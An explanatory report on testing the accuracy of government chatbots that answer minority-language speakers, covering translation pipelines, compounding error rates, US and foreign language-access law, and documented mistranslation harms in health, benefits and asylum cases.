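# Safety assurance for government chatbots serving minority-language citizens

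## How government chatbots answer in other languages

A government chatbot is a program, usually on a public agency's website, that answers questions people type or speak in ordinary language, such as how to renew a passport, whether a new job affects a benefit, or which office takes an application. Older chatbots matched each question to a scripted answer. Many newer ones use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to write a new answer each time. Often the program first finds relevant passages in approved documents and then has the model write from them. A chatbot that works this way is called retrieval-grounded. Since the same models can write in dozens of languages, an agency can now offer a service in Vietnamese or Tamil without employing anyone who reads the language.

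An agency needs to know whether its chatbot is accurate and harmless in each language. An accurate answer is correct and complete under the rules that apply to the person asking. An answer is inaccurate if it holds in most states but not in that person's, or if it leaves out the deadline. A harmless chatbot avoids dangerous or abusive content and responds properly to people at risk. For example, someone who mentions while asking about housing that her husband hits her needs more than a list of forms. Safety assurance consists of the tests, reviews and records that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. The stated use matters because a chatbot's record on passport questions in English is very weak evidence of how well it answers questions about food aid in Haitian Creole.

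### Who depends on these systems

The US government describes people who speak English less than "very well" as limited English proficient (LEP). *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, puts their number at about 28.5 million people aged five and over as of 2024. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) gives 27.6 million, probably because the underlying surveys are from different years. The Commission's figure is 8.7% of the population over five, and about 38% of the 71 million people who speak a language other than English at home. The definition concerns spoken English, and the Census Bureau relies on households to rate themselves. Someone who speaks English well enough to fall outside the count may still be unable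 to follow a letter about their rent subsidy, so the totals only roughly track how many people would struggle with a written answer in English.

Here, a minority language means any language other than the government's main working language. Agencies come to serve speakers of these languages in different ways, which affect the resources available to each agency.

An official language has legal standing, and the government usually employs translators for it and has an agreed vocabulary for official business. Singapore's official languages are English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. An indigenous language, such as Navajo in the United States or Māori in New Zealand, may also have legal standing, but it often has few speakers and little published text. An immigrant language may have an enormous literature from its country of origin but almost nothing on the benefits rules of the country where its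 speakers now live. These categories overlap. In Singapore, Malay is both official and indigenous to the region, while Tamil arrived with migrants and became official. A 2025 executive order made English the official language of the United States, where Spanish, by far the most common other language, has no official federal status.

### What governments run now

The US government launched America.gov in September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a site that takes questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, draws on more than 29,000 official sources, and lists the sources for each answer. Users need no account, and they can upload a PDF from an agency and ask what it means. Google supplies the technology, and *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026) says the company aims to help 100 million people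 reach federal services faster. *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* (Will, 2026) reports that Ed Forst, head of the General Services Administration, called the site his "moonshot" at a Google conference in October. He expects that, if it works, more people will do more of their business with the government.

America.gov accepts spoken questions in English, Spanish and French, but not in Chinese or Vietnamese, which each have far more LEP speakers in the country than French does. Oberoi doesn't list the languages available for typed questions or written answers. Gemini, the underlying model, can write in many more than three languages, so a question typed in Vietnamese may well get a Vietnamese reply, but that doesn't mean an agency has tested such replies and stands behind them.

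America.gov advises visitors to double-check important information and provides its sources so they can do so. Where those sources are in English, the people who most need a translated answer cannot read them to check it. The site only provides information for now, but the government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals there in 2027. A misunderstood question could then lead to a wrong entry on an application.

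Singapore began a public trial of its chatbot, Chat.Gov.SG, in August 2026. Officials said it does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The chatbot summarises official websites and the content of SupportGoWhere, the government's portal for support schemes. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* states that the chatbot does not assess eligibility or submit applications. It also does not provide "100% accurate translations", because official terms may not translate perfectly. This implies that the chatbot answers in languages other than English, though the notice does not name them. The portal is available in all four official languages, according to Smart Nation's *Multilingual Digital Services*, so the chatbot has at least some official text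 in each to draw on.

These two are the newest of many chatbots. GovTech, the Singapore agency behind much of the country's public software, has reported more than 100 chatbots across over 60 agencies on its shared platform, with an average of over 800,000 queries a month. About a fifth of them serve government staff. The platform mixes scripted answers with generated ones, which matters for translation because a person can translate and approve a scripted answer once, before any user sees it.

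### One question through three designs

Suppose a woman in Texas wants to apply for SNAP, the federal food-aid programme that many people still call food stamps. Her adult brother lives with her family but buys and cooks his own food. She asks, in Spanish, whether his wages count: *Mi hermano vive con nosotros, pero compra y cocina su comida. ¿Su sueldo cuenta para los cupones de alimentos?*

SNAP counts the income of a household, which it defines mainly as people who live together and usually buy and prepare meals together. An adult brother who buys and cooks his own food is generally a separate household, so the right answer is that his wages do not count. A wrong answer would be a severe error, one that could deprive someone of a benefit or legal right, or harm their health or safety. His sister might report his wages and lose the benefit, or never apply.

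**Translating through English.** The agency already has a chatbot that works in English and puts translation software on either side of it.

1. The software identifies the language and translates the question into English.
2. The English chatbot searches its documents and writes an English answer.
3. The software translates that answer into Spanish.

*Su comida* can mean his food, her food, their food or your food. If the software translates the phrase as "he buys and cooks their food", the brother appears to buy and cook for the whole family, which reverses the correct answer. The everyday phrase *cupones de alimentos* may be translated as "food coupons", which is a poorer match for documents that use the name SNAP. When the chatbot looks for information in English, it may find a general page on income and miss the one on who belongs to a household, a mistake that would also affect English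 speakers. When the answer is translated back into Spanish, "household" can become *familia*. The woman is then told that only her family's income counts, which would include her brother's.

This design leaves English text in the records for staff to read, but that is less of a safeguard than it looks. A reviewer who sees a question about a brother who cooks for everyone, followed by a correct answer to it, will mark the conversation as fine even if the citizen asked something else.

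When a chatbot answers directly, a multilingual model receives the citizen's Spanish question without translation. To find documents, the system typically converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers whatever their language. It picks the closest passages, most of which are in English, and the model uses them to write an answer in Spanish.

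The model now receives her actual words, including the "but" that makes "his own food" the natural reading, and it can prompt her to clarify. This is better than working from a translation that has already fixed one reading. The system still has to interpret the question, find the rule and express it in Spanish. The search may favour passages that resemble the question in wording over passages that answer it. The model may fill a gap with information in its training data about food aid in other states and years, and it is still as likely to use *familia* wrongly. Because there is no intermediate English, an employee who reads no Spanish cannot check the conversation unless someone translates it afterwards, which can introduce new mistakes.

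**Retrieving pages that people have translated.** The agency can instead restrict the search to Spanish pages that its staff or contractors have written or checked. The chatbot finds the passage on households and either shows it word for word or summarises it, with a link. The woman gets a translator's carefully chosen wording of the rule. She can also read the source herself, which she can't do with either of the other designs when the sources are in English.

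Good pages of this kind exist. The US government has run an official Spanish site since 2003, and USAGov's *Speaking your language* (2023) explains that its staff practise "transcreation", which means rewriting a message to have the same implications and emotional effect in Spanish rather than match it literally. Some places also require translations by law. Rutgers' *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey’s Public Services* (2026) notes that New Jersey requires executive-branch bodies that serve the public directly to translate vital documents into several languages.

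A chatbot that answers from an agency's Spanish pages is weakest where those pages are missing or out of date. There may be a Spanish page on how to apply but none on brothers who cook for themselves. If the agency updates the English page in October and the Spanish one in March, the chatbot will repeat a lapsed rule in the months between. Even when the page includes the condition about eating separately, a summary can drop it. When the search finds nothing, the system can say so and offer to connect the user with a person, or it can fall back on machine translation. If it doesn't disclose the translation, the user cannot know that the answer, unlike earlier ones, isn't based on the agency's own Spanish text.

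It is also getting harder to tell which pages a person has translated. In June 2026, Singapore's digital ministry began testing Polyglot, a tool that uses a language model to produce Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions of pages on its website. Officers can correct the output by hand, and a banner tells readers that AI did the translation, according to *New pilot trials AI translations of online govt resources* (Koh, 2026). *Digital accessibility* (Wong, 2026) reports that by October a widget called EasyTranslate had handled more than 125,000 translations from about 20 government websites. Such tools are useful to readers, but a chatbot that searches translated pages needs a label on each one that records whether a person has checked it. Without these labels, the agency may believe it has the human-translated design when it is using machine translation.

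Real systems often mix these designs, so knowing only that a chatbot supports Spanish is of little use to an agency. The agency also needs to know how the system processes Spanish questions and whether it processes Tamil questions the same way.

### How the errors add up

Take the design that goes through English, and suppose that each of its three stages is right 95% of the time and that a mistake at any stage spoils the answer. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that trouble at one stage makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all three go right is then

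0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86%. One answer in seven is wrong. An English speaker, whose question passes only through the middle stage, gets a right answer 95% of the time. The difference of roughly nine percentage points is an example of a language gap: the difference in a system's measured performance between the majority language and another language on matched questions. If the user speaks her question and the speech recognition is also right 95% of the time, the total drops to 81%. To bring a three-stage system back up to 95%, each stage would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

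Errors at different stages are probably not independent, although assuming so simplifies the calculation. If every stage is 95% accurate, overall accuracy can range from 85%, when no two errors fall on the same question, to 95%, when all the errors fall on the same questions. The figure that assumes independence is near the bottom of that range. Actual accuracy is likely higher because errors tend to cluster on hard questions, such as a long, misspelled one full of local terms, which is difficult at every stage.

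When errors cluster among particular users, a chatbot's overall accuracy can hide how badly it serves them. Suppose a chatbot produces each answer in three stages, all of which must be right. Nine users in ten write standard Spanish, and each stage is right 98% of the time for them. The rest use a regional variety that the software handles badly, and each stage is right only 68% of the time for them. Each stage still averages 95%, and 88% of all answers are right, compared with 86% if errors at each stage were independent. But users of the regional variety get a right answer only 31% of the time, and an agency that looks only at the average would not find this out.

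This calculation can also overestimate accuracy. An agency's 95% for the English stage usually comes from tests with clean English questions, but translated questions may be stilted or missing a name. If accuracy falls to 90% on that kind of input, the total is 81%, and separate tests of the three stages would not reveal the drop. Occasionally, translation errors cancel out. *Cupones* may become "coupons" and then *cupones* again in the answer, which does no harm if the search still finds the right page. Only a test of the whole chain, from the user's question to the answer she reads, captures both effects.

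Such a test also has to cover the middle stage, which can introduce errors even when the translation is perfect. The Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau tried its government's MyGOV AI Chat after a relaunch in 2026 and asked about a recent state election. The chatbot gave the wrong name for the current chief minister of Negeri Sembilan.

### Why some languages fare worse

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training and testing AI models. Even a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource. Quechua and Hausa, for example, appear far less often in models' training text than Dutch does.

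The shortage of examples weakens several stages at once. A model learns words and grammar from examples, so its first weaknesses are in rare constructions and official terms, which are common in benefits rules. Translation software learns best from parallel text, the same document in two languages, but for many pairs the main parallel texts are religious works or software menus, which contain little about rent subsidies. Some of the web text in smaller languages is itself poor machine translation, so models train on earlier errors. Models also process text in fragments whose boundaries largely suit common languages. A word in Amharic or Khmer often breaks into many more pieces than its English equivalent, which makes processing slower and more expensive. The numerical matching that finds documents across languages is also less reliable because it has fewer examples to learn from. In a low-resource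 language, every stage in the earlier calculation is therefore likely to start below 95%, and the losses multiply. If three stages are each 85% accurate, the chatbot gives a right answer only 61% of the time.

Sometimes a language has plenty of text, but the text is about another country. Koh's account of Polyglot gives two examples from Singapore. Common translation tools translate "government" into Malay as *kerajaan*, the usual word in Malaysia, a constitutional monarchy, but translators in Singapore, a republic, prefer *pemerintah*. The same tools translate "Chinatown" into Chinese as *tang ren jie*, the usual name, but Singaporeans call theirs *niu che shui*. To address such errors, the Polyglot team pairs the language model with a government database of approved terms. Neither error would cause anyone to lose a benefit, but a similar error in the name of a benefit or office could leave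 a reader searching for something that does not exist in her country.

Even very small tests can reveal such problems. At a 2025 hackathon, a GovTech team tested a multilingual chatbot for reporting municipal problems with seven people and learned that it had written *Selamat Jalan*, which Malay speakers say to someone leaving on a journey, instead of *Selamat Hari*, which begins a greeting for a particular day. Any Malay speaker would notice that error at once. But only someone who knows both the language and the programme would notice that *familia* has replaced "household" in an otherwise fluent paragraph, and such people are scarce in the languages where the software is weakest. The Commission on Civil Rights found that agencies struggled to find interpreters for less common languages and relied too heavily on machine translation.

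## What language-access law requires of automated translation

In the United States, how far an agency may rely on machine translation depends mostly on who runs the service and who pays for it. Federal agencies now have almost no general duty to answer in languages other than English. State and local agencies that take federal money still have that duty, although the federal government has narrowed what it treats as a breach. The strictest federal rule applies to health programmes, where a qualified human translator must review machine translation of important text.

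### From the Civil Rights Act to the four-factor test

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. The statute does not mention language, but in 1970 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare took the position that excluding people who speak little English could be national-origin discrimination.

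In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court considered San Francisco's public schools, which taught in English and gave no extra help to about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry who did not speak it. The Court held that giving every pupil the same teachers, textbooks and curriculum was not equal treatment for children who could not understand the lessons. By the same reasoning, an agency that offers everyone the same English chatbot could be discriminating against people who cannot read its answers.

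The pupils did not have to show that anyone meant them harm. Their claim was one of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral falls much harder on one group. The Court limited such claims in another language case, *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which Martha Sandoval sued Alabama for giving its driving-licence test only in English. A majority held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that individuals cannot sue under the federal regulations that also prohibited disparate impact. The majority assumed, without deciding, that those regulations were valid, so federal agencies could still enforce them by investigating complaints and, as a last resort, cutting off funds.

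President Clinton had meanwhile signed Executive Order 13166 in August 2000. It told each federal agency to plan how people with limited English could use the agency's own services, and it told agencies that hand out money to write guidance for the recipients. The Justice Department's guidance, final in 2002, asked recipients to weigh four factors in deciding how much help they owed:

1. the number or proportion of people with limited English among those the programme serves;
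2. how often they come into contact with it;
3. how important the programme is to their lives;
4. the resources available and the cost of helping.

A county benefits office with thousands of Vietnamese-speaking clients would have to provide a good deal of language help, but a small museum with a few such visitors a year would have to provide very little. The guidance also described a safe harbour, a level of effort the department would accept as strong evidence of compliance. To qualify, a recipient had to translate its vital documents for every language group that made up at least 5% of the people it served or 1,000 people, whichever was smaller.

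All of this concerned how much to translate. To check quality, the guidance suggested using a second translator or back-translation (translating the text back into English to see whether the meaning survived), but it set no standard for accuracy.

The Department of Justice's *A Snapshot of Federal Agency Language Access Progress*, a 2024 review, covered draft language-access plans from 40 federal agencies. Nearly half of the plans included quality-control standards, while at least three-quarters described how the agency did or would put translated content online. At least 11 of the 40 plans must therefore have covered online translations without including standards for checking them. Some of those agencies may have checked translations anyway, but their plans lacked standards even though Clinton's order was still in force and the department was coaching agencies on their plans.

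### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14224, which President Trump signed on March 1, 2025, made English the official language, revoked Clinton's order, and instructed the Attorney General to withdraw the guidance issued under that order. The 2002 guidance, with its four factors, ended on March 21. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2025) states that Title VI still applies to recipients and that denying someone language help "can be evidence of discrimination" in some circumstances.

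On July 14 the Attorney General sent all federal agencies the Department of Justice memo *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). She asked them to identify programmes that might serve the public better in English alone, where the law allows it. She also encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" for people with limited English, and to consider spending any savings on English teaching. Where an agency judges a multilingual service critical to its mission, the translation should be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative. Agencies make the final decisions and do not have to stop any service they already offer. The memo does not define responsible use or provide a method for establishing accuracy.

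The Attorney General promised new guidance within 180 days, by January 10, 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. LEP.gov, the site that held the department's advice and training materials on language access, went offline in July 2025 for an internal review. According to the notice now in its place, the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025), replacements will follow once the new guidance is out. When the Treasury gave notice in March 2026 that it had withdrawn its own guidance, it still expected to issue an updated version, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Dumps English Learner Protections*. Federal agencies are thus officially encouraged to use AI translation, but they have no official instructions for doing it well.

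The July memo also ended the department's reliance on disparate impact under Title VI and directed other agencies to do the same. The Department of Justice (2025) then deleted the relevant parts of its regulations, effective December 10. Homeland Security followed in June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DHS Trims Title VI Rules to Match New Directive*, and the Department of Transportation made the same change. The Education Department dropped its rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), in the same week as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

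These changes matter for chatbots because language gaps are nearly always unintended. Suppose a state's chatbot is right 95% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Haitian Creole. Under the old regulations, a federal investigator could have treated the gap as a possible violation and pressed the state to justify or fix it. An investigator now needs evidence that the state meant to disadvantage Haitians. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that officials acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A state that knew about the gap and launched the chatbot anyway might still pass this test.

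Figures on language gaps can still serve as legal evidence, since HHS says it will weigh statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent. But the people affected have lost their main route to a remedy. Since *Sandoval*, they have been unable to bring disparate-impact claims themselves, and the agencies that could act for them have now stopped doing so. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, concludes that those affected are "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

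### Who owes what now

Title VI applies to recipients of federal money, not to the federal government's own services. The general duty of those services to provide language access came from Clinton's order and ended with it. The Constitution has not provided a substitute. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), which the Attorney General cites, a federal appeals court allowed the government to provide forms and instructions for Social Security disability benefits only in English. No general language-access law therefore requires America.gov to answer a question in Vietnamese, or sets a standard for the answer if it does.

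A state office that runs SNAP must still comply with Title VI and the programme's own statute, the Food and Nutrition Act. The Act requires states to use bilingual staff and printed material in areas where a substantial number of low-income households speak a language other than English, and an executive order cannot repeal that requirement. A state therefore could not replace its bilingual staff in those areas with a chatbot. If it offers a chatbot as well, however, the Act sets no standard for how good the chatbot's Spanish must be.

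| Who runs the chatbot | Main language duty | Standard for machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency outside health, such as the one behind America.gov | No general duty since March 2025 | Advice in the July 2025 memo to translate accurately and mark English as authoritative |
| State or local agency with federal money, such as a SNAP office | Title VI, which several departments now enforce only against intentional discrimination, and the programme's own rules | None in Title VI |
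| Health programme that HHS runs or funds, such as Medicare or a state Medicaid office | Reasonable steps to give each person meaningful access | Review of important text by a qualified human translator |
| District of Columbia agency | Under local law, access equal to that of English speakers | Advice to have qualified people check the output |

If a state runs Medicaid and SNAP through one website and one chatbot, it could be required to have a human review a translated answer about Medicaid but not the next answer to the same person about SNAP.

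### When a person must review the translation

The health rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. Unlike Title VI, it also covers the health-insurance marketplaces and programmes that the federal government administers (National Health Law Program (NHeLP), 2025). Hospitals that accept Medicare and doctors who receive Medicaid payments, for example, must comply (HHS, *Section 1557* fact sheet).

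HHS issued the current regulation in 2024. Under 45 C.F.R. § 92.201(c)(3), which eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* sets out in full, a qualified human translator must review machine translation in any of these situations:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

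A text needs to meet only one of these conditions, and most useful answers about Medicaid will. "Household" and "countable income" are technical terms, and an answer about eligibility bears directly on someone's benefits. Directions to a clinic's car park probably meet none of the conditions. For such text, HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organisations, advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

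A qualified translator has shown proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can use any specialised vocabulary the text needs, and translates without "changes, omissions, or additions". According to the letter, an employee's own claim to know Korean is not enough.

### Whether a live chatbot answer counts

Neither the rule nor the letter mentions chatbots. HHS describes machine translation as automated, text-based and instant, so whether a chatbot's output counts as machine translation depends on how the chatbot produces its text.

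The rule clearly covers a chatbot that translates through English. Software instantly turns the chatbot's English answer into Spanish, and if the answer concerns someone's benefits, a translator must review the Spanish version. The regulation sets no deadline for the review, but the letter allows a later check only where an emergency makes an earlier one impossible, such as when a paramedic has no interpreter. Even then, the check must follow as soon as practicable. This implies that in ordinary cases the user must wait for the review before receiving the answer.

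Few agencies could have a translator check every chatbot answer. Suppose a Medicaid office's chatbot gives 10,000 Spanish answers a month, each about 100 words. A translator who checks 1,000 words an hour would need 1,000 hours to check those million words, so the office would need six or seven full-time translators for Spanish alone. It would also need them at night, when many people use chatbots because the office is closed.

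It is unclear whether the human-review rule applies when a multilingual model writes its answer directly in Spanish, and neither HHS nor the courts appear to have settled the matter. The rule's purpose favours covering such answers, because the model usually takes information from an English page and delivers it in Spanish, and the reader runs the same risk if the model gets it wrong. Excluding these answers would also let an agency avoid human review by removing the English draft, which is the one part of the process that its staff can read. But the rule's wording leaves room for doubt, because an agency could argue that the model composes text and does not translate it, so a translator has no source document to compare it with. Either way, the regulation separately requires language help to be accurate and timely.

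A chatbot can comply most easily by drawing on pages that people have translated. If it shows a passage word for word, the translator has already done the review. If it writes a new Spanish summary of a Spanish page, it is not translating, so the review requirement probably does not apply. But the requirement covers only translation errors, and a summary that leaves out a condition can do as much harm as a mistranslation.

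A health programme that adds a voice to its chatbot must still offer a qualified interpreter to anyone entitled to interpretation. HHS describes such an interpreter as a person with tested skills and professional ethics. A patient may decline the interpreter and use the chatbot, but the programme may not decide this for her.

### Whether the health rule is still in force

The review requirement was in force as of July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi voided parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list § 92.201 among the affected provisions. On June 1, HHS said it would continue to enforce the regulation's protections against national-origin discrimination. The eCFR text of July 20 still contained the paragraph on machine translation. The department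 retreated from disparate impact days later, but LeadingAge notes that this changed only the Title VI regulations.

HHS may soon rewrite the regulation. The government's 2026 list of planned rules includes a new proposal on Section 1557, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The Center expects it to concern sex discrimination, but HHS had not published the text when the Center wrote. The department could also relax the requirement without changing the regulation. The letter explaining when a translator may check the text afterwards dates from December 2024, under the previous administration, and does not bind the public.

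### The administration's case and its critics

The administration's first argument for its language policy is that English gives people a way into civic life, so the government does more for them by helping them learn it than by translating everything. In announcing the July memo, the Department of Justice said Clinton's order strained federal resources and impeded the assimilation of new Americans. The memo adds that many people thought the old order required more translation than the law did, and that new technology can overcome language barriers at lower cost.

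One argument against disparate-impact rules is that an agency cannot widen a statute by regulation. Congress prohibited discrimination "on the ground of" national origin, and the Supreme Court has read those words to mean intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice also considers the old rules unfair to recipients of federal funds, because a state could break them through an outcome it didn't know about. To protect itself, the state would have to study its results by race and national origin and perhaps adjust its services to even them out, which the department regards as discrimination.

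Critics reply that much of the old law survives. NHeLP's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of state and local recipients. The National Immigration Law Center's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) makes a similar case. When the Justice Department deleted its disparate-impact rules, NHeLP objected that the rules had let communities challenge barriers that only appear neutral, including those facing people with limited English.

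After *Sandoval*, the administration has strong support for reading the statute to cover only intentional discrimination. Its claim that language and national origin are separate is more open to dispute. The Attorney General's own footnotes cite courts that have linked the two, including a federal court in Florida that in 2017 called their relationship a matter of common sense. Recipients still have duties, as the critics rightly say, but those duties do little to protect someone misinformed by a carelessly tested chatbot when the government acts only against deliberate discrimination.

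Both sides could favour AI translation. If it is cheap, agencies can offer languages they have never offered before, which the critics would presumably welcome. But the translations have to be accurate, and the Attorney General suspended the department's published advice on language services in the same memo that recommended AI translation.

### A local guide and two federal proposals

The District of Columbia has more detailed advice. Its Language Access Act of 2004 entitles people with limited English to take part in public services to the same extent as English speakers. The D.C. Office of Human Rights' *Best Practices for Language Access* (November 20, 2025) treats agency websites as vital documents, which the Act requires agencies to translate. An agency can pay professional translators, or it can use machine translation and do a "quality assurance" check before the site goes live. In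 that check, bilingual staff or professional translators review the output, and the mayor's offices for particular communities confirm it. The agency then has to deal promptly with readers' reports of mistakes. These are recommendations, but an agency that ignores them risks being found to have broken the Act.

A chatbot's answers can't be checked before publication, as a web page can, because they don't exist until someone asks a question. The guide's advice on handheld interpreting devices fits chatbots better, although it was written for staff at a counter. Staff should use the devices only when little is at stake, such as when giving directions or answering general questions. Conversations about legal rights, medical advice or informed consent need a human interpreter. By that standard, a chatbot could tell a woman where to apply for food aid, but a person should tell her whether her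 brother's wages affect her eligibility.

Some of the guide is out of date. Although it lists ChatGPT among its tools, it describes translation software as storing words and their relative positions to estimate which ones occur together, which is closer to the statistical systems of the 2000s than to a language model. The recommended disclaimer is also awkward, because in it the city declines all responsibility for the accuracy of a translation that the guide says must be legally sufficient.

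In May 2026, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which can only advise, recommended that Congress consider writing Clinton's order into statute. Its proposed framework for deciding when to provide language help closely follows the four factors of 2002. The Commission also urged agencies to adopt "appropriate quality controls" for machine translation and AI, but its summary of recommendations does not specify what those are. In July, members of Congress introduced a Language Access for All Act, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

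### Duties towards official minority languages

Where a minority language has official status, the law tends to require equal service in both languages, which is a stricter standard than requiring an agency to take reasonable steps.

The Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011 gave Welsh official status and allowed the government to set standards for public bodies. These standards typically require a local council to provide the text of every page on its website in Welsh, keep the Welsh pages fully functional, and treat Welsh no less favourably than English. Similar standards cover apps. The Welsh Language Commissioner can investigate a complaint and impose a penalty of up to £5,000. The right to Welsh services does not depend on needing a translation, as nearly all adult Welsh speakers also speak English.

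The standards predate AI chatbots but would naturally extend to one on a council's website. If the chatbot gave wrong answers twice as often in Welsh as in English, the council would arguably be treating Welsh less favourably. A complaint would rest mainly on that language gap, which has lost most of its legal weight under Title VI, and nobody would have to prove that the council intended it.

Canada's constitution gives English and French equal status in federal institutions. The public can use either language with an institution's head office, and with its other offices where there is significant demand or the nature of the office justifies it. The Official Languages Act implements these rights and lets people complain to a commissioner and then go to court. In *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the two language communities must receive services of equal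 quality, and that identical services may not achieve this if the communities have different needs. This reasoning is close to that of *Lau*. Canada's federal statutes are also equally authoritative in both languages, whereas the US Attorney General wants the English version of every translated notice to be the authoritative one.

A Welsh council has to work harder than the Canadian government to meet a similar duty to treat two languages equally. There is far less Welsh text than French text for training models, and Welsh has far fewer speakers. The Canadian government also employs many people who can read a chatbot's answers in both English and French.

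Neither country extends these rights to every minority language. Canada's Indigenous Languages Act of 2019 allows federal institutions to offer services in Indigenous languages where they have the capacity and there is enough demand, but gives the public no general right to them. A Polish speaker in Cardiff has no claim under the Welsh standards but may have one under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which still prohibits indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. A service provider can defend a practice by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

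### What the law leaves unsaid about proof

None of these laws sets a measure of accuracy for chatbots. The health rule comes closest by requiring that language help be "accurate", but it has no error rate, no minimum number of test questions and no requirement to test each language separately, so an agency cannot tell from the text whether 95% accuracy is enough. Average accuracy may even be the wrong measure, because the duty is to take reasonable steps for "each individual", and the official who judges compliance must give substantial weight to the particular communication at issue. A good average in Spanish would help an agency show that it had taken reasonable steps, but a wrong answer about someone's insulin would still be inaccurate.

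The main safeguard in American law is a skilled human translator. This works for a leaflet, which a translator can approve once for every reader. But a chatbot writes new answers, so a translator who approves 200 of them has not checked the next 10,000. The 200 may be good evidence about the rest, depending on how the agency chose them and what else people ask. The health rule does not specify whether reviewing a sample is ever enough.

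The standard for translators is also hard to apply to a chatbot. It forbids omissions, but a chatbot that answers from a ten-page document has to leave out nearly all of it. An omission matters only if it changes the answer for the person asking. To judge that, a reviewer needs to know the programme's rules as well as both languages. The official definition of a qualified translator covers specialised vocabulary but not knowledge of who is eligible for what.

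Title VI's focus on intent may discourage agencies from testing their chatbots in minority languages. If an agency tests its chatbot in Haitian Creole and finds that it performs much worse than in English, a complainant could use the results as partial evidence of intent. A person who received a wrong answer is unlikely to have much evidence of her own. She would need to show what the chatbot told her, and the language-access rules do not require the agency to keep the conversation.

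## Reported failures in benefits, immigration and health services

Showing that a mistranslation caused harm requires the original text, the translation and an account of what happened next. In most reported cases the error is easier to prove than the harm, because the person might have fared badly anyway or because nobody looked for the people who believed the wrong text.

### A vaccine that was "not necessary"

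In January 2021, the Virginia Department of Health's website said in English that the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required", but its machine translation told Spanish readers that the vaccine was "not necessary". The mistake is easy to make because Spanish *necesario* can mean either "required" or "needed". On a museum sign, *no es necesario reservar* just means that visitors don't have to book. When the word describes a vaccine, it can suggest that people don't need it. *No es obligatoria* ("it is not compulsory") would have kept the original meaning.

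Anyone who read both languages could compare the two versions, and a local television station soon reported the error, so it certainly happened. How much harm it did is much less clear. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights writes that the translation caused confusion. It cites Chi-Ser Tran, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, who testified that a reader could have taken the Spanish to mean that nobody needed the vaccine. That is a reasonable reading, but neither Tran nor the Commission identifies anyone who went unvaccinated because of it. Doses were scarce that January, so many readers would have had to wait anyway and could have heard better advice in the meantime.

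The error was still severe, since it could have seriously harmed someone's health. It occurred in a phrase of two plain words in Spanish, which translation software handles better than most languages. An agency that checked only rare languages and difficult text would have missed it.

Much of health care happens in conversation, and a conversation translated on a phone usually leaves no text to check. Zahra Rahimi, who came to the United States from Afghanistan as a teenager, told the Commission that she used Google Translate to explain symptoms when her family saw a doctor. She remembered struggling for the right words while both sides grew frustrated. Nobody can now tell whether the translations left out a symptom.

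In Britain, an advocate for psychiatric patients relied on Google Translate for written information about the rights of people detained under the Mental Health Act. The advocate learned that the translation made almost no sense only because an interpreter later happened to see it. Those rights include appealing against detention, and a patient who couldn't understand the text might have missed the chance.

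### Asylum papers and a changed pronoun

People who seek asylum in the United States have to complete the application in English. Since 2005, judges have been free to doubt an applicant's honesty because of any inconsistency in her account, even on a minor point, so a small translation error can seriously damage her case.

*AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) describes one such error. A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan told interviewers that she had gone through an event alone. Her written statement seemed to place other people with her, and a US court denied her claim over the discrepancy. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the papers in 2020 and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

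Mirkhail knew the language and had the documents, so she was well placed to find the error. Rest of World relies on her account of the judge's reasoning and does not quote the ruling, and asylum judges often give several reasons for a refusal. The case is therefore good evidence that software changed a fact that mattered to the court, but weaker evidence that the woman would otherwise have been granted asylum.

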